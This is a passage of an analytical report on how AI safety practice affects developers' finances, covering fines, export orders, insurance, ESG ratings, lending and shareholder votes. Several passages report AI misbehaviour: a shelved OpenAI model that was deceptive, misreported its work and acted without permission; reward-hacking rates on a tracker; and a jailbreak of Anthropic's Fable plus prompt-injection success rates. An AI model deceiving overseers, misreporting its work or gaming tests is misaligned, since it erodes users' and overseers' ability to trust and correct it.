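A stock market listing gives employees more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed American companies from punishing staff for reporting suspected securities fraud. An Anthropic engineer who reasonably believes the prospectus misdescribes the company's safeguards can now rely on this law. Whether or not a company is listed, the SEC can also pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Neither provision does much to help an employee who thinks that a model is dangerous to the public but that the company has told its investors the truth.

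## How weak safety practice could cost shareholders, and when it would not

A developer whose model causes harm can face damages, fines, a ban on selling, delayed releases, or the loss of customers or staff. For scale, Anthropic's market value was near $1.18 trillion in late November, according to Hindustan Times, so a loss of about $12 billion would have reduced it by 1 percent. The shares have risen since, and on 4 December they were 45 percent above the offer price, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That price implies a value of about $1.6 trillion, which would make the percentages below about a quarter smaller.

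### Damages and fines

The largest settlement by a frontier developer so far appears to be the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay writers whose books it had copied from pirate websites. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* calls the sum unprecedented. The case was unrelated to safety, but it shows how large a payment the company can absorb. The settlement equaled 0.8 percent of the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic that month, and would be 0.13 percent of the November 2026 value.

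Accidents in other industries can cost far more. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 killed 11 people and cost BP about $65 billion in clean-up, penalties and compensation. The same bill would equal 5.5 percent of Anthropic's value. The source of the oil was clear, but if criminals used a model to attack a power grid, a court would first have to decide how much of the blame belonged to the developer.

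Fines are smaller still. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, so the calculation is:

- largest fine: 0.03 × $68 billion = about $2 billion
- share of the company's value: $2 billion ÷ $1,180 billion = 0.17 percent

Even this overstates what Anthropic could have owed in 2026, because the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, and 3 percent of that is $138 million.

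A fine based on revenue barely affects a company whose value depends on future growth. Investors valued Anthropic at about 17 times its annualised revenue. If they had valued it at twice its revenue, as they might a mature manufacturer, the EU's maximum fine would have cost 1.5 percent of its value. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, so the state would need to prove some 2,000 violations to match the EU's maximum.

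The EU can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost much more than a fine.

### An order to stop selling

Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed on sale. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

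We found no figure for the lost sales, but we can calculate an upper limit. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter, so second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion. If Anthropic had lost all its revenue for 18 of the second quarter's 91 days, it would have lost $2.3 billion, or about 0.2 percent of its November value. The real loss must have been much smaller, because most of the business continued.

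Investors had more reason to worry that the government might issue another such order. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) tried to estimate the order's effect by comparing forecasts made before and after it. The median forecast of Anthropic's value 90 days after listing stayed near $1.1 trillion. But the low end, which the forecaster thought Anthropic had a one in ten chance of falling below, dropped from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the order ended. These figures are one forecaster's judgement from before the shares traded, so they don't measure what investors lost. The order didn't delay the share offering, which came about four weeks earlier than the forecaster's median date.

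The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic was to blame for the order. Anthropic said the government had described only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work without a jailbreak. According to media reports cited by Fortune (2026), researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the weakness and took it to the White House. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said Anthropic had "refused to fix" it. Before the models returned, Anthropic added a filter that it said blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fable evidently had a weakness to fix, though that doesn't mean it was unusually vulnerable.

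Other evidence suggests that Anthropic's safety practice was unusually strong. Anthropic had the best overall grade in the AI Safety Index, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it tested the restored model. FAR.AI broke xAI's Grok 4.5 easily, yet no similar order against xAI is known. This is probably because Fable was better at finding software vulnerabilities, so even a small gap in its safeguards alarmed officials. OpenAI, which ranks second in the Index, also held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, CNA reports. A careful developer with a very capable model may therefore face more risk of government intervention than a careless one with a weaker model.

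Poor safety practice can also shut a company out of markets. SpaceX told investors that it had lost access to some markets after authorities began investigating harmful content. But an investor can't predict government action from a safety grade alone, and may need to consider a model's capabilities and its developer's relationship with the government just as closely.

### Delayed and cancelled releases

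In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped training its top models on tasks that involve external tools, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. About a week later, on 28 September, it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

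OpenAI's sales then stalled. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's outlook. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* puts the shortfall at about $12 billion.

If the cancelled release caused the whole gap, and the gap opened steadily over October and November, annualized revenue would have been $6 billion too low on average for those two months, a loss of about $1 billion. That is less than 0.1 percent of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation in its latest financing. The loss would keep growing if the customers never came back.

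Cancelling GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI less than $1 billion. People familiar with the company's finances mostly blamed the disappointing reception of the next model, GPT-6.2, for the loss. Releasing GPT-6.1 might also have cost OpenAI money, since customers could have stopped paying for a model that lied about its work.

A developer with strict tests will sometimes have to hold back a model that a developer with no tests would release on time, so a delay isn't always a sign of poor safety practice. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The avoidable cost comes from finding a problem late. OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 when it decided not to sell it, and has also committed to around $750 billion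 of computing by the end of the decade, whether or not it has a new model to sell.

### Lost customers and staff

The New Republic reports that Anthropic gets about a fifth of its revenue from two business customers. At the third-quarter rate, losing both would cost Anthropic $13.6 billion in revenue a year, more than six times the largest EU fine calculated above.

If Anthropic lost revenue, its profit would fall by a larger percentage, because customers pay mainly for what they use while many of its computing costs are fixed. Its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter, so its adjusted costs were $89 for every $100 of revenue. If revenue fell to $80 and costs stayed at $89, a profit of $11 would become a loss of $9. Anthropic could cut some costs, but probably not quickly.

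However, customers don't always leave after an accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analysis firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike still kept about 97 percent of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the following months, partly because replacing security software across a large company is slow and risky. AI customers can probably leave more easily, since a program that uses one developer's model can often switch to another's.

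Safety measures can drive customers away too. Anthropic keeps data from Fable customers for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that this "carries real costs for us with customers". Many users also complained that Fable's safeguards blocked too much.

Anthropic lost the US government as a customer after refusing to relax its limits on how its models could be used. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and that Trump responded in February by ordering federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus says these events may cause "material revenue losses". The article gives no amount. Shareholders who approve of the limits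 may consider them worth the lost revenue, but they would still bear the loss.

The cost of losing staff is harder to measure. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) counts keeping key employees among the more mundane risks in the prospectus. But Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety, and founded Anthropic. The stock market now values Anthropic more highly than OpenAI's latest investors value OpenAI.

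OpenAI didn't lose $1.6 trillion when they left. It might never have built the same products if they had stayed, and safety wasn't their only disagreement with the company. But no settlement or fine has hurt a frontier developer nearly as much as a competitor of that size can.

### Losses that shareholders never pay

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose everything they invested but don't have to pay a company's remaining debts. If a company causes more damage than it is worth, its shareholders lose at most the company's value, and other people bear the rest. This weakens the financial case for preventing the worst accidents.

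Suppose that a developer is worth $1 trillion and that a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Assume also that courts make the developer pay for all the damage it can afford. The measure's yearly value is then 0.001 × D to society, and 0.001 × D or 0.001 × V to shareholders, whichever is smaller:

| Damage from the disaster | Value of the measure to shareholders | Value to society |
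|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $10 billion |

For a $10 trillion disaster, a measure that costs $3 billion a year would leave society $7 billion better off but shareholders $2 billion worse off. A company run only for its shareholders would not pay for it. Shareholders would gain even less than the table indicates if victims couldn't prove who had harmed them, or if the law didn't hold the developer responsible.

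In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed "judgment-proof" injurers, who can't pay in full for the harm they cause. He showed that they tend to take too little care and do too much dangerous activity. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because it would partly cover losses they would never have to pay.

Large companies can be in this position. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion or more in wildfire liability. It settled with the victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares. The trust that pays them has covered only about 70 percent of each approved claim.

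Shavell also found that the legal rule matters. Suppose the $3 billion measure lowers the yearly chance of the $10 trillion disaster from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careful. The measure saves shareholders only 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion, so the company skips it.

Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would count the measure as reasonable care, taking it removes the whole expected liability of 0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion. The measure is then worth $3 billion even to a company that could never pay for the disaster. But the court has to know what reasonable care is, and researchers still disagree about what a frontier developer should do.

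Khomyn reaches a similar conclusion about investment, arguing that AI safety is a public good with a negative private return. A public good benefits everyone, including people who didn't pay for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. In the example, shareholders spend $3 billion and get $1 billion back, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Some goes to competitors, because the backlash from a disaster would hurt them too.

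The argument applies more to some safety work than to other safety work. If the measure cost $500 million instead of $3 billion, it would be worth the money even to shareholders. Developers can also charge for protection against prompt injection, which mainly helps the paying customer. Khomyn's description fits measures against large harms to outsiders much better, and those harms concern the writers of safety scorecards most.

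A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic could also choose to spend the $3 billion for other people's benefit. The balancing duty described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) legally allows its directors to accept a loss. But it puts little pressure on them to do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, not the people the company might harm.

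Share prices are no guide to the risk of human extinction, because extinction would make every company's shares worthless. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, jokes that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and bonds will perform identically. Fear of extinction therefore gives an investor no financial reason to prefer a careful developer's shares to a careless one's.

### Customers who want reliability, and investors who own everything

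One reply to Khomyn is that customers will pay for safety when it also makes a product better. The faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 support this. A business that lets an agent handle its accounts needs to know that the agent will do only what it was asked and report truthfully afterwards. An agent that behaves this way benefits the developer, its customer and the public.

GPT-6.2's reception suggests that this reply has limits, because a better safety result didn't guarantee sales. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking on Gray Swan's tracker. But Forlini quotes one early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, even though Opus 5.5 cheated about five times as often on the tracker. One tester is weak evidence, and customers may not have known about the cheating rates.

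Customers also have little reason to pay for protection they don't need themselves. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts gains almost nothing from a filter that stops terrorists from using the same model, and it is worse off whenever the filter blocks one of its legitimate requests.

The other reply is that large pension and index funds own shares in nearly every listed company. James Hawley and Andrew Williams called them "universal owners" in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). Such a fund can't avoid the losses from a disaster by not investing in the developer that caused it, because the damage also lowers the value of its shares in banks, airlines and power companies.

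If the $10 trillion disaster would cost other listed companies $3 trillion, on top of the $1 trillion that the developer's shareholders would lose, whether an investor should support the $3 billion measure depends on what else they own. An investor who owns 1 percent of the developer alone would pay $30 million a year for a benefit worth $10 million, and should oppose it. One who owns 1 percent of every listed company would pay the same $30 million for a benefit worth $40 million, and should support it.

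Trouble at one developer can affect the rest of the market. Forlini reports that on the Friday when news of OpenAI's slow sales came out, Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 percent. NDTV Profit adds that South Korea's main share index dropped 5.2 percent and Japan's 2.7 percent. Investors were also reacting to a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive.

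But weak revenue unsettled investors that day, and a long safety pause could also weaken revenue. AI companies have accounted for nearly three-quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500, according to The New Republic, so a universal owner also has a lot to lose if developers slow down. It should want them to prevent disasters, but it may not want them to be as careful as the public would like. Many of the people who would suffer in a disaster own no shares, so their losses wouldn't appear in any fund's accounts.

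### What releasing first is worth

A developer has to weigh all these costs against what it gains by getting a model to customers sooner. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz partly attributes to customers disliking several of its models while OpenAI's were improving.

Anthropic's growth gives a rough estimate of how much revenue a delay could cost. Revenue that rises 45 percent in a quarter rises about 13 percent a month, so a delay that set this growth back by one month would leave revenue about 12 percent lower. At $68 billion a year, that is $8 billion, four times the largest EU fine. This estimate is probably too high for a single delayed model, because existing models and new computing capacity also drive growth, and a company may catch up later.

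A much smaller gain could still tempt shareholders to take a large risk. Suppose that releasing a model a month early, with less testing, adds 1 percent to the value of a $1 trillion developer, or $10 billion. Shareholders gain on average as long as the early release adds less than one percentage point to the chance of an accident that wipes out the company. If the accident would do $10 trillion of damage, a one-point increase in its probability costs society $100 billion on average, ten times the shareholders' $10 billion gain.

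But releasing first doesn't guarantee the gain. Google's Neon model came out in late November and is already taking customers from competitors, according to Forlini, while OpenAI hardly grew despite having a new model on the market. A developer that rushes out a poor model may give up safety without gaining sales.

Much of the cost of delay also depends on what competitors do. If every developer waited a month, each would earn its revenue later, but none would lose customers to a competitor that hadn't waited. Anthropic wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry, and it warns in its prospectus that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures. An American rule could remove that worry about OpenAI or xAI, but not about Chinese competitors.

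## How rating agencies, lenders, insurers and shareholders treat AI safety

Few investors estimate themselves what a developer's accidents might cost. Many asset managers buy ESG ratings, lenders consult credit ratings, and both want to know what insurers will cover. These assessments can differ greatly from the safety scorecards. Anthropic has the best grade in the AI Safety Index, but the agency Morningstar Sustainalytics gave it a High ESG Risk Rating shortly before its shares began trading in November 2026.

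Even Max Tegmark, president of the Index's publisher, doesn't treat Anthropic's C+ as a recommendation. In his view, a company can be the most careful of nine developers and still be too dangerous. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) names him among at least 80 people who signed a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". He urged prospective shareholders to think twice.

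### How Anthropic can have the best grade and a High risk rating

Sustainalytics tries to estimate how much ESG risk remains after a company's management has dealt with what it can:

1. Analysts estimate the company's exposure, which is the risk that comes with its kind of business.
2. They separate the part that good management could reduce from the part that no management could.
3. They judge how much of the manageable part the company has dealt with through its policies, programmes and conduct.
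4. They subtract this managed risk from the exposure. The result is Low from 10 to 20 points, Medium from 20 to 30, High from 30 to 40, and Severe above that.

A lower score is better, so the better-managed of two companies can still get the worse rating. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Frontier developer | Accounting software company |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60 | 25 |
| Part that management could reduce (90 percent) | 54 | 22.5 |
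| Share of that part dealt with | 45 percent | 25 percent |
| Managed risk | 24.3 | 5.6 |
| Remaining risk | 35.7 (High) | 19.4 (Low) |

The developer deals with a much larger share of its manageable risk, but it had far more to begin with. The AI Safety Index has no equivalent of the exposure score. Its reviewers compare frontier developers with each other and with their own idea of good practice. They don't compare Anthropic with a lower-risk business such as an accounting software company.

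The two ratings also cover different subjects. Lupu (2026), in *Sustainalytics: Anthropic's High ESG Risk Brings AI Governance Concerns Into Focus*, names three main drivers of the rating: product governance, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics. Product governance, which includes harmful outputs and misuse of models, is closest to what the scorecards assess. Lupu credits Anthropic with a written safety policy, a board committee on safety and risk, and certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification shows that a company has a management system, but it doesn't require a model to pass any particular test for dangerous abilities.

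Lupu thinks business ethics may prove the most important of the three in the long term, and much of that concern is about conflicts of interest. Morningstar estimated that nearly $500 billion of Anthropic's $819 billion in computing commitments, or about 61 percent, involved suppliers with their own AI ambitions, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Some of these suppliers are also Anthropic shareholders. Fixing every weakness in Claude's safeguards would not simplify these relationships.

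Sustainalytics also found that Anthropic disclosed less about some risks than its exposure to them warrants. Anthropic gives meaningful information on safety, privacy and cybersecurity, but less on how it handles conflicts of interest, intellectual property and compliance. It therefore discloses the most about the subjects that the AI Safety Index covers.

Better safety practice could still improve the ESG rating. Suppose product governance accounts for 15 of the developer's 60 points of exposure in the example. If the developer raised the share of this risk that it manages from 45 to 90 percent, its managed risk would rise by about 6 points and its remaining risk would fall to 29.6, just inside the Medium band. That would take a very large improvement, though, and a company might gain the same 6 points more easily by writing better policies on several other subjects.

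### Other ESG ratings

Older Sustainalytics ratings suggest that a parent company's rating may reveal little about its AI laboratory. As of 2024, the agency rated Microsoft low risk, Alphabet medium risk and Meta high risk. Meta was in the band Anthropic is in now, although Meta has a D+ in the AI Safety Index. Alphabet was in a better band, although Google DeepMind has a lower grade than Anthropic. The ratings are two years apart, so the comparison is loose, but the pattern makes sense because an analyst rating all of Alphabet considers many things besides how Google tests Gemini.

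MSCI, another large agency, rates companies from AAA to CCC against others in the same industry. In 2023 it placed Microsoft among the leaders and Meta among the laggards. MSCI's list of issues at that time didn't include AI model safety as a separate item. An analyst would have had to consider it under a heading such as product safety or data security, and MSCI uses only some headings for each industry. The choice of industry could therefore matter a great deal for SpaceX, which owns Grok. An agency that classed SpaceX as an aerospace company would compare it with makers of aircraft and missiles.

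S&P Global's *How an engaged, transparent approach provides a higher quality view of sustainability* (2026) describes an approach that goes beyond the usual focus on risks to the company itself and also considers the company's effects on society and the environment. In principle, S&P Global could therefore mark down a developer for harm that cost the developer nothing. The paper also notes critics' complaint that many other frameworks reward "tick-box" disclosure over real results, though S&P Global has an interest in repeating it because it sells a competing product.

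Independent research supports the view that ESG ratings are inconsistent. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ratings of six agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. More than half of the disagreement arose because agencies measured the same subject differently, and most of the rest because they covered different subjects. Two agencies that both consider "AI governance" could therefore reach different conclusions about xAI.

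### What worries lenders

Hindustan Times reports that bond fund managers expect Moody's, S&P and Fitch to rate Anthropic in the double-B range, as KBRA did in June 2026. The managers' main worry is the $900 billion of spending commitments, and none of the reasons the article gives for the expected rating concerns safety practice.

The timing of the payments explains much of the worry. Nearly $70 billion falls due within a year and about $447.5 billion by 2030. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO: Oversubscription proves appetite, not understanding* (2026) puts Anthropic's cash and investments at $132 billion before the money from the share offering. That would cover the first year's payments almost twice. The offering and the private sale alongside it raised another $107.3 billion before costs. To pay everything due by 2030, Anthropic would still have to find about $208 billion from its business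 or from new loans:

- 447.5 − 132 − 107.3 = $208.2 billion

Banks were willing to lend in the short term. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was about to complete a credit line larger than the roughly $10 billion it had sought. But long-term borrowing may be expensive. Junior debt issued in deals to finance Anthropic has traded at yields above 10 percent, and many pension funds and insurers may not buy bonds with a speculative rating. If Anthropic borrowed $100 billion at a rate two percentage points higher than an investment-grade company pays, the extra interest would be $2 billion a year, about as much as the largest EU fine.

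A credit agency that took safety into account could give developers a strong financial reason to improve. Its ratings would matter less directly to shareholders. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thinks Anthropic's credit rating matters more to lenders than to shareholders, according to Asianet Newsable.

Credit rating agencies have penalised poor security before, but they can be slow. Hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. Moody's lowered its outlook for the company from stable to negative in May 2019, some 20 months after Equifax disclosed the breach, and cited the resulting costs. By then the damage was visible in the company's finances, so the change gave investors no advance warning of weak security.

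Lenders have a reason to want more caution than shareholders do. If a developer releases a model early and gains $10 billion in market value, its shareholders keep the gain and its lenders receive the same interest as before. But both lose if the early release causes a disaster that bankrupts the company. A lender should therefore be happy for the developer to spend another month on testing.

A year-long pause would worry the lender more, because the developer would still owe its suppliers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that slower releases would not undermine the company's revenue growth, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*. A lender to a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments would want to see the calculations behind that claim.

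Lenders can also ask for things that a small shareholder can't. The Business Times points out that they negotiate reporting duties, veto rights and events that trigger early repayment. They could use similar terms for safety, for example by requiring the developer to report within three days if one of its agents breaks into another company's systems.

### What insurers exclude

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American insurance industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest lets an insurer refuse liability claims for injury or property damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a wider "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect companies and their directors against claims over their decisions and professional work.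 Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so their existence doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

The main difficulty is that one faulty model can harm thousands of customers at the same time. Suppose that an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 in a year because of an AI error. The expected total is $10 million in both of these cases:

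- If the errors are independent, about 100 businesses will claim. The total will almost always be between $7 million and $13 million, so the insurer can charge a little over $1,000 per business and expect to stay solvent.
- If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

An insurer could charge the same premium in the second case only if it held a very large reserve. Many insurers will prefer to exclude the risk or limit how much they pay. The second case may often be more realistic, since a handful of developers supply most of the leading models.

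Developers have trouble buying enough cover for themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though some people familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay writers in its copyright settlement. According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to settle claims. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it may be unable to insure its liability, which suggests that the problem continues.

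### What insurers will cover after a test

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI, and some require tests first. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses that businesses suffer when an AI tool performs badly. It assesses the tool before insuring it and pays if performance later falls well below the original level, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers drops from 95 percent to 85 percent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has written its own safety standard for AI agents and offers insurance together with audits against that standard.

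These policies mostly concern mistakes that are frequent enough to measure. Prompt injection could fit the model well, because it harms the customer and outsiders can test for it. The Gray Swan results imply that a single attack would succeed about 0.16 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 17 percent of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, if attempts are independent. Say that a business expects 100 attacks a year and that each success would cost it $20,000. Its expected annual loss would be:

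- with Argon: 100 × 0.0016 × $20,000 = $3,200
- with Nemotron: 100 × 0.17 × $20,000 = $340,000

An insurer that trusted the test could offer a far lower premium to a business that used Argon, and Google could then charge more for the model. The business might also get a lower premium by adding filters to Nemotron. Google or the business would then have a financial reason to reduce the risk.

Insurers can't make the same calculation for an attack on a power grid. They have no record of past losses to estimate the probability from, and the damage could exceed what they can pay. A customer's policy also wouldn't normally compensate the victims of a crime that somebody else committed with the same model. Insurers may therefore reward developers for reliable products well before they reward them for preventing the disasters that dominate the safety scorecards.

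### Investors who asked Anthropic to wait

Some shareholders' representatives objected to Anthropic's public offering on safety grounds. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, first asked the company to delay the offering, according to *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*, published by Investing.com. The group then asked Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of the banks managing the sale, to postpone it. On 10 November, the group published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious.

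New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, also wrote to Dario Amodei. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that he asked Anthropic to delay its IPO until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Levine cited Amodei's own call for a slowdown, arguing that a company that wants prudence in frontier AI development should also show it in the timing of its offering. The reports of his letter mention no safety scorecard.

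Anthropic went ahead with its share sale nine days after SOC's letter to investors. It could do without a few cautious investors because, by the fourth day of marketing, it had orders for about six times as many shares as it was selling, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction, so true demand was probably lower, but even half the orders would have covered the sale about three times over.

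The buyers had access to the company's warnings about catastrophe. Chamath Palihapitiya, who runs a venture capital firm, argued that if Anthropic's claims about safety were accurate, buyers would insist on a much lower price. Brad Gerstner, whose firm has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, saw "huge appetite" for the leading AI companies. Both men could be right if most buyers doubt the warnings, or if they believe them but expect other people to bear most of the harm.

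### Funds that can't refuse to buy

Levine's funds will probably own more of Anthropic whatever he thinks of the company, because the city tracks the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* quotes his office as saying that the funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index. At the end of August, the funds had about $330 billion in assets and only about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic.

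The funds' exposure to Anthropic could grow substantially. If $80 billion of the city's money tracked the index and Anthropic made up 0.1 percent of the index (both figures are invented), the funds would own $80 million of Anthropic's shares, more than eleven times their present exposure. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the same issue for private savers, warning in Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* that millions of people with retirement accounts in index funds will quickly become shareholders.

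A fund that has to hold a developer's shares can't punish the developer by selling them. But it can vote, write to the board or support other shareholders' proposals, so a safety scorecard may be more useful to it for questioning the company than for deciding whether to trade.

### How much a vote can achieve

Founders control the votes at several of these companies. According to The Business Times, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14 percent of Meta but casts about 61 percent of the votes, and all ten shareholder proposals at the company's May 2026 meeting failed. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes however many new shares the company issues. Even if their special share lapses, other shareholders would need 85 percent of all ordinary Class A shares to take back the board seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills. Damodaran calls this design "deviously self-serving" and thinks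 it should make the shares cheaper.

The official result of a vote can therefore hide what outside shareholders want. If the founders oppose a proposal and every share votes, most of the other shareholders have supported it once the total passes these levels:

| Company | Votes the founders control | Total support that means a majority of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 61 percent | about 19.5 percent |
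| Alphabet | about 51 percent | about 24.5 percent |
| Anthropic | 50.1 percent | about 25 percent |
| Microsoft | very few | about 50 percent |

A proposal with 20 percent support would be a clear defeat at Microsoft, but at Meta it would mean that Zuckerberg had outvoted most of the other shareholders. Most American shareholder proposals are only advisory, so boards can usually ignore them even when they pass.

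Microsoft's votes are the easiest to interpret because no founder controls the company. In December 2023, about 21 percent of votes supported a proposal for a report on misinformation from generative AI. A year later, about 36 percent supported a proposal for a report on how Microsoft obtains and uses data to train its models. At Amazon, which also has no controlling shareholder, only about a tenth of votes in May 2024 favoured a new board committee on AI. Investors may have preferred the training-data proposal because they could easily imagine lawsuits over training data, although the proposals also differed in wording and sponsors. None of them was mainly about weapons or loss of control over AI.

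Companies also gained more freedom to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In November 2025 the SEC announced that, for the coming proxy season, it would stop giving its opinion on most requests to exclude proposals. Companies had usually wanted the SEC's staff to agree before they left one out.

### What large investors say they expect

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a universal owner that holds about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, published its expectations on AI in 2023. It expects boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, and it expects companies to explain their systems and manage the risks. These expectations are so broad that a company with a well-written policy but weak tests could claim to meet them.

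Glass Lewis, which advises large funds on shareholder votes, added AI to its US guidelines for 2025. It may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders. An accident that hurts thousands of people outside the company but leaves its share price unchanged might therefore not count against the board. The policy also applies mainly after harm has occurred, too late for a fund's vote to prevent it.

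Specialists in responsible investment don't necessarily focus on how models behave either. Bailard's Blaine Townsend told Raimonde that when his firm evaluates an AI company's disclosures, it looks at whether data centres are in already polluted communities and how much water and energy they use. These are real burdens on other people, and some are easier to measure than the chance of losing control of a model. But a developer could satisfy Bailard on all three and still get an F for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index.

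## What share prices and returns show so far

If investors think an accident has made a developer less valuable, its share price should fall when they hear about it. But shares fall for many other reasons, so a drop on the day of bad news proves little by itself. Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of the news from other market movements.

### How an event study works

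The researcher first measures how the share normally moves with the market. *The Price of Permission* (2026), for instance, uses daily prices from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. This gives two numbers. Beta (β) is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent, and alpha (α) is the average daily return left over. The researcher then calculates the abnormal return, the part of a day's price change that the market doesn't explain:

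- abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Adding up the abnormal returns over the days around the event gives the cumulative abnormal return.

For example, on SpaceX's worst reported day, 5 August, its shares fell 13.6 percent while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 0.83 percent (Avcioglu 2026, *Dow closes at record high as tech losses drag S&P 500*). If SpaceX's alpha is 0 and its beta is 1.5 (both assumed), the market explains a fall of about 1.2 percent. The abnormal return is then −13.6 + 1.2 = −12.4 percent. The news that day was that SpaceX had spent $18.4 billion on equipment and buildings in one quarter, six times as much as before and more than investors had expected.

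An event study measures only how investors react to news that surprises them during the chosen days, and investors can misjudge what that news is worth. *Event Studies* describes 2026 evidence that abnormal returns at takeover announcements were uncorrelated with later measures of the value the deals created.
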